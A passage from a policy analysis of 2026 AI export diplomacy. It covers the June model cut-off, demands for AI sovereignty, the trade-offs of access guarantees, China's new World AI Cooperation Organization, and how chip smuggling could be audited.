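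Even a government that cooperates fully may close only one of an adversary's routes to a substitute. In Commey's model, the adversary's total chance per year of finding one is the sum of its chances through each independent route. If resellers in cooperative countries account for 0.20 of the baseline 0.95, shutting all of them would lower the total to 0.75 and raise the average wait from 12.6 to 16 months. Considerable diplomatic effort would have gained less than four months. The same countries might do more good by arresting people who attack from their territory, since arrests still work after the model has arrived.

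### What the June cut-off did to the bargain

A supplier enforces conditions by threatening to withdraw what it supplies, and since June 2026 many governments have worried mainly about withdrawal. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy when Washington's order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models. They argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. On that view, a defence ministry that relies on an American model has given Washington control over part of its country's defences.

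The Stanford program reports that the international reaction focused more on this "kill switch" than on the dangerous abilities that had prompted the order. This strengthened the case for *AI sovereignty*, a loose term that in practice mostly means a country keeping enough control to make its own choices. Few governments expect to build everything themselves, but many want a domestic or open-weight alternative in case they lose access to foreign AI.

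There is better evidence of changed attitudes than of changed budgets. Just Security describes India as hedging against heavy reliance on American technology, and attributes this to Washington's move away from a rules-based export system. The June order was only one part of that move. Many sovereign AI projects predate June, and the Stanford program finds that a good number lack clear funding or expertise. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to combine negotiated access guarantees, models run on domestic servers, open weights as a fallback, shared regional computing, and continued spending on skills and basic security.

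An access guarantee protects the recipient by limiting the supplier's power to cut it off. If Washington promises never to cut off Brazil, it loses its main way of enforcing whatever Brazil promised. If it keeps the right to do so, Brazil has good reason to keep a copy of Qwen. A contract could narrow the problem by listing the grounds for suspension, requiring notice and letting hospitals and network defenders keep their access during a dispute, but both governments would have to believe that the next American president would honour it.

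Some sovereignty demands also conflict with monitoring. Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026) summarises an April 2026 CNAS proposal for Washington to offer confidential computing, carefully evaluated open-weight models and partnerships with local companies. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it, so that even the data centre's operator can't read it. A health ministry would welcome that, but a provider that can't see its customers' prompts can't catch propagandists as OpenAI caught the Russian and Iranian ones, by reading what they typed. The exports program makes a smaller concession to sovereignty. In exceptional cases, it lets a foreign company supply the main hardware or the models in a package for its own country.

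Recipients have their own bargaining power. The Stanford program mentions critical minerals, cheap energy, large markets and valuable local data. A country may be able to use this leverage only once, because suppliers will look elsewhere afterwards. Middle powers could also pool their purchasing to support a "third stack" that relied on neither Washington nor Beijing. However, the program expects that they would struggle to agree on standards and that the United States would court them one at a time.

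How hard a recipient bargains depends on whether it needs the best model. By August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. OpenRouter's customers aren't representative of the world's ministries, but if a free model is good enough for tax records and translation, Washington can get a recipient to accept safety conditions only in exchange for AI for other uses, such as advanced cyber defence.

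### What China offers

A government can download a Chinese model such as Kimi or GLM without signing anything and keep it permanently, which meets the demand for sovereignty better than any American promise of access. But Beijing then cannot enforce conditions on how that copy is used, even if it wanted to.

Beijing has also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes that it is an intergovernmental body outside the UN system, although the UN's secretary-general attended the ceremony. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries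 Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

This membership gives China a forum where it can talk to sanctioned and non-aligned states together, which the United States lacks. So far the organisation's aims are mostly general. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) refers to beneficial, safe and fair development but doesn't mention inspections or limits on use. If China came to fear attacks carried out with Chinese models, it could use the organisation to reach agreements on cybercrime evidence or DNA screening with governments that would ignore an American request.

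The two powers are already competing for some of the same countries. Indonesia and Brazil helped found the Chinese organisation in July, and both are among the five countries that BIS singled out for chip licences in November. BIS did not cite their membership as a reason, but Indonesian officials can compare the two offers. Other governments accept technology from both powers. Saudi Arabia's Humain has received American chips, while the country's municipal ministry has signed agreements with Huawei, ByteDance and Lenovo on AI for managing cities, HRF reports. A country with two suppliers can more easily refuse conditions from either.

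### How much engagement could matter

A sceptic can grant that all these agreements are sincere and still expect little from them. The governments most willing to sign are the least likely to attack anyone. Chip conditions work only while the United States can withhold more chips, so they are really a form of control at the source. The UAE's terms changed within eight months because American priorities changed. An Iranian agency can download the next GLM model regardless of what Qatar promises, and nobody can check what the agency does with it. On this view, the time and money governments spend on this diplomacy would do more good if they went to fixing software.

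Supporters of engagement can answer that source control already relies on foreign governments. BIS can forbid a sale to a smuggler, but it needs Malaysian or Emirati officials to search the warehouse. Once a supplier publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control their use, and many harmful users will be criminals whom their own governments could arrest. Software repairs help everyone, but they don't stop a criminal gang from trying again. Even an imperfect agreement with thirty governments would leave that gang fewer places to work from.

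Much of this disagreement is about facts that investigators could establish, such as who carries out most of the serious attacks that use open-weight models. Local police matter a great deal if the attackers are mostly criminals, as they apparently were in the South Korean breaches, but very little if they are intelligence services. Investigators could also establish what recipient governments would give in exchange for assured access to the best models. If a non-aligned government accepted real limits on its own agencies, that would be strong evidence for engagement, but the Gulf deals announced so far contain no such limits.

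The effect of a host government's help on smuggling should be the easiest to measure. Inspectors could count the chips in data centres in countries that have signed security agreements and compare the losses with those elsewhere. Nvidia needed several rounds of visits to account for Megaspeed's 136,000 chips. Qatar expects up to 300,000, and a published audit of them would show whether a cooperative government makes counting easier.
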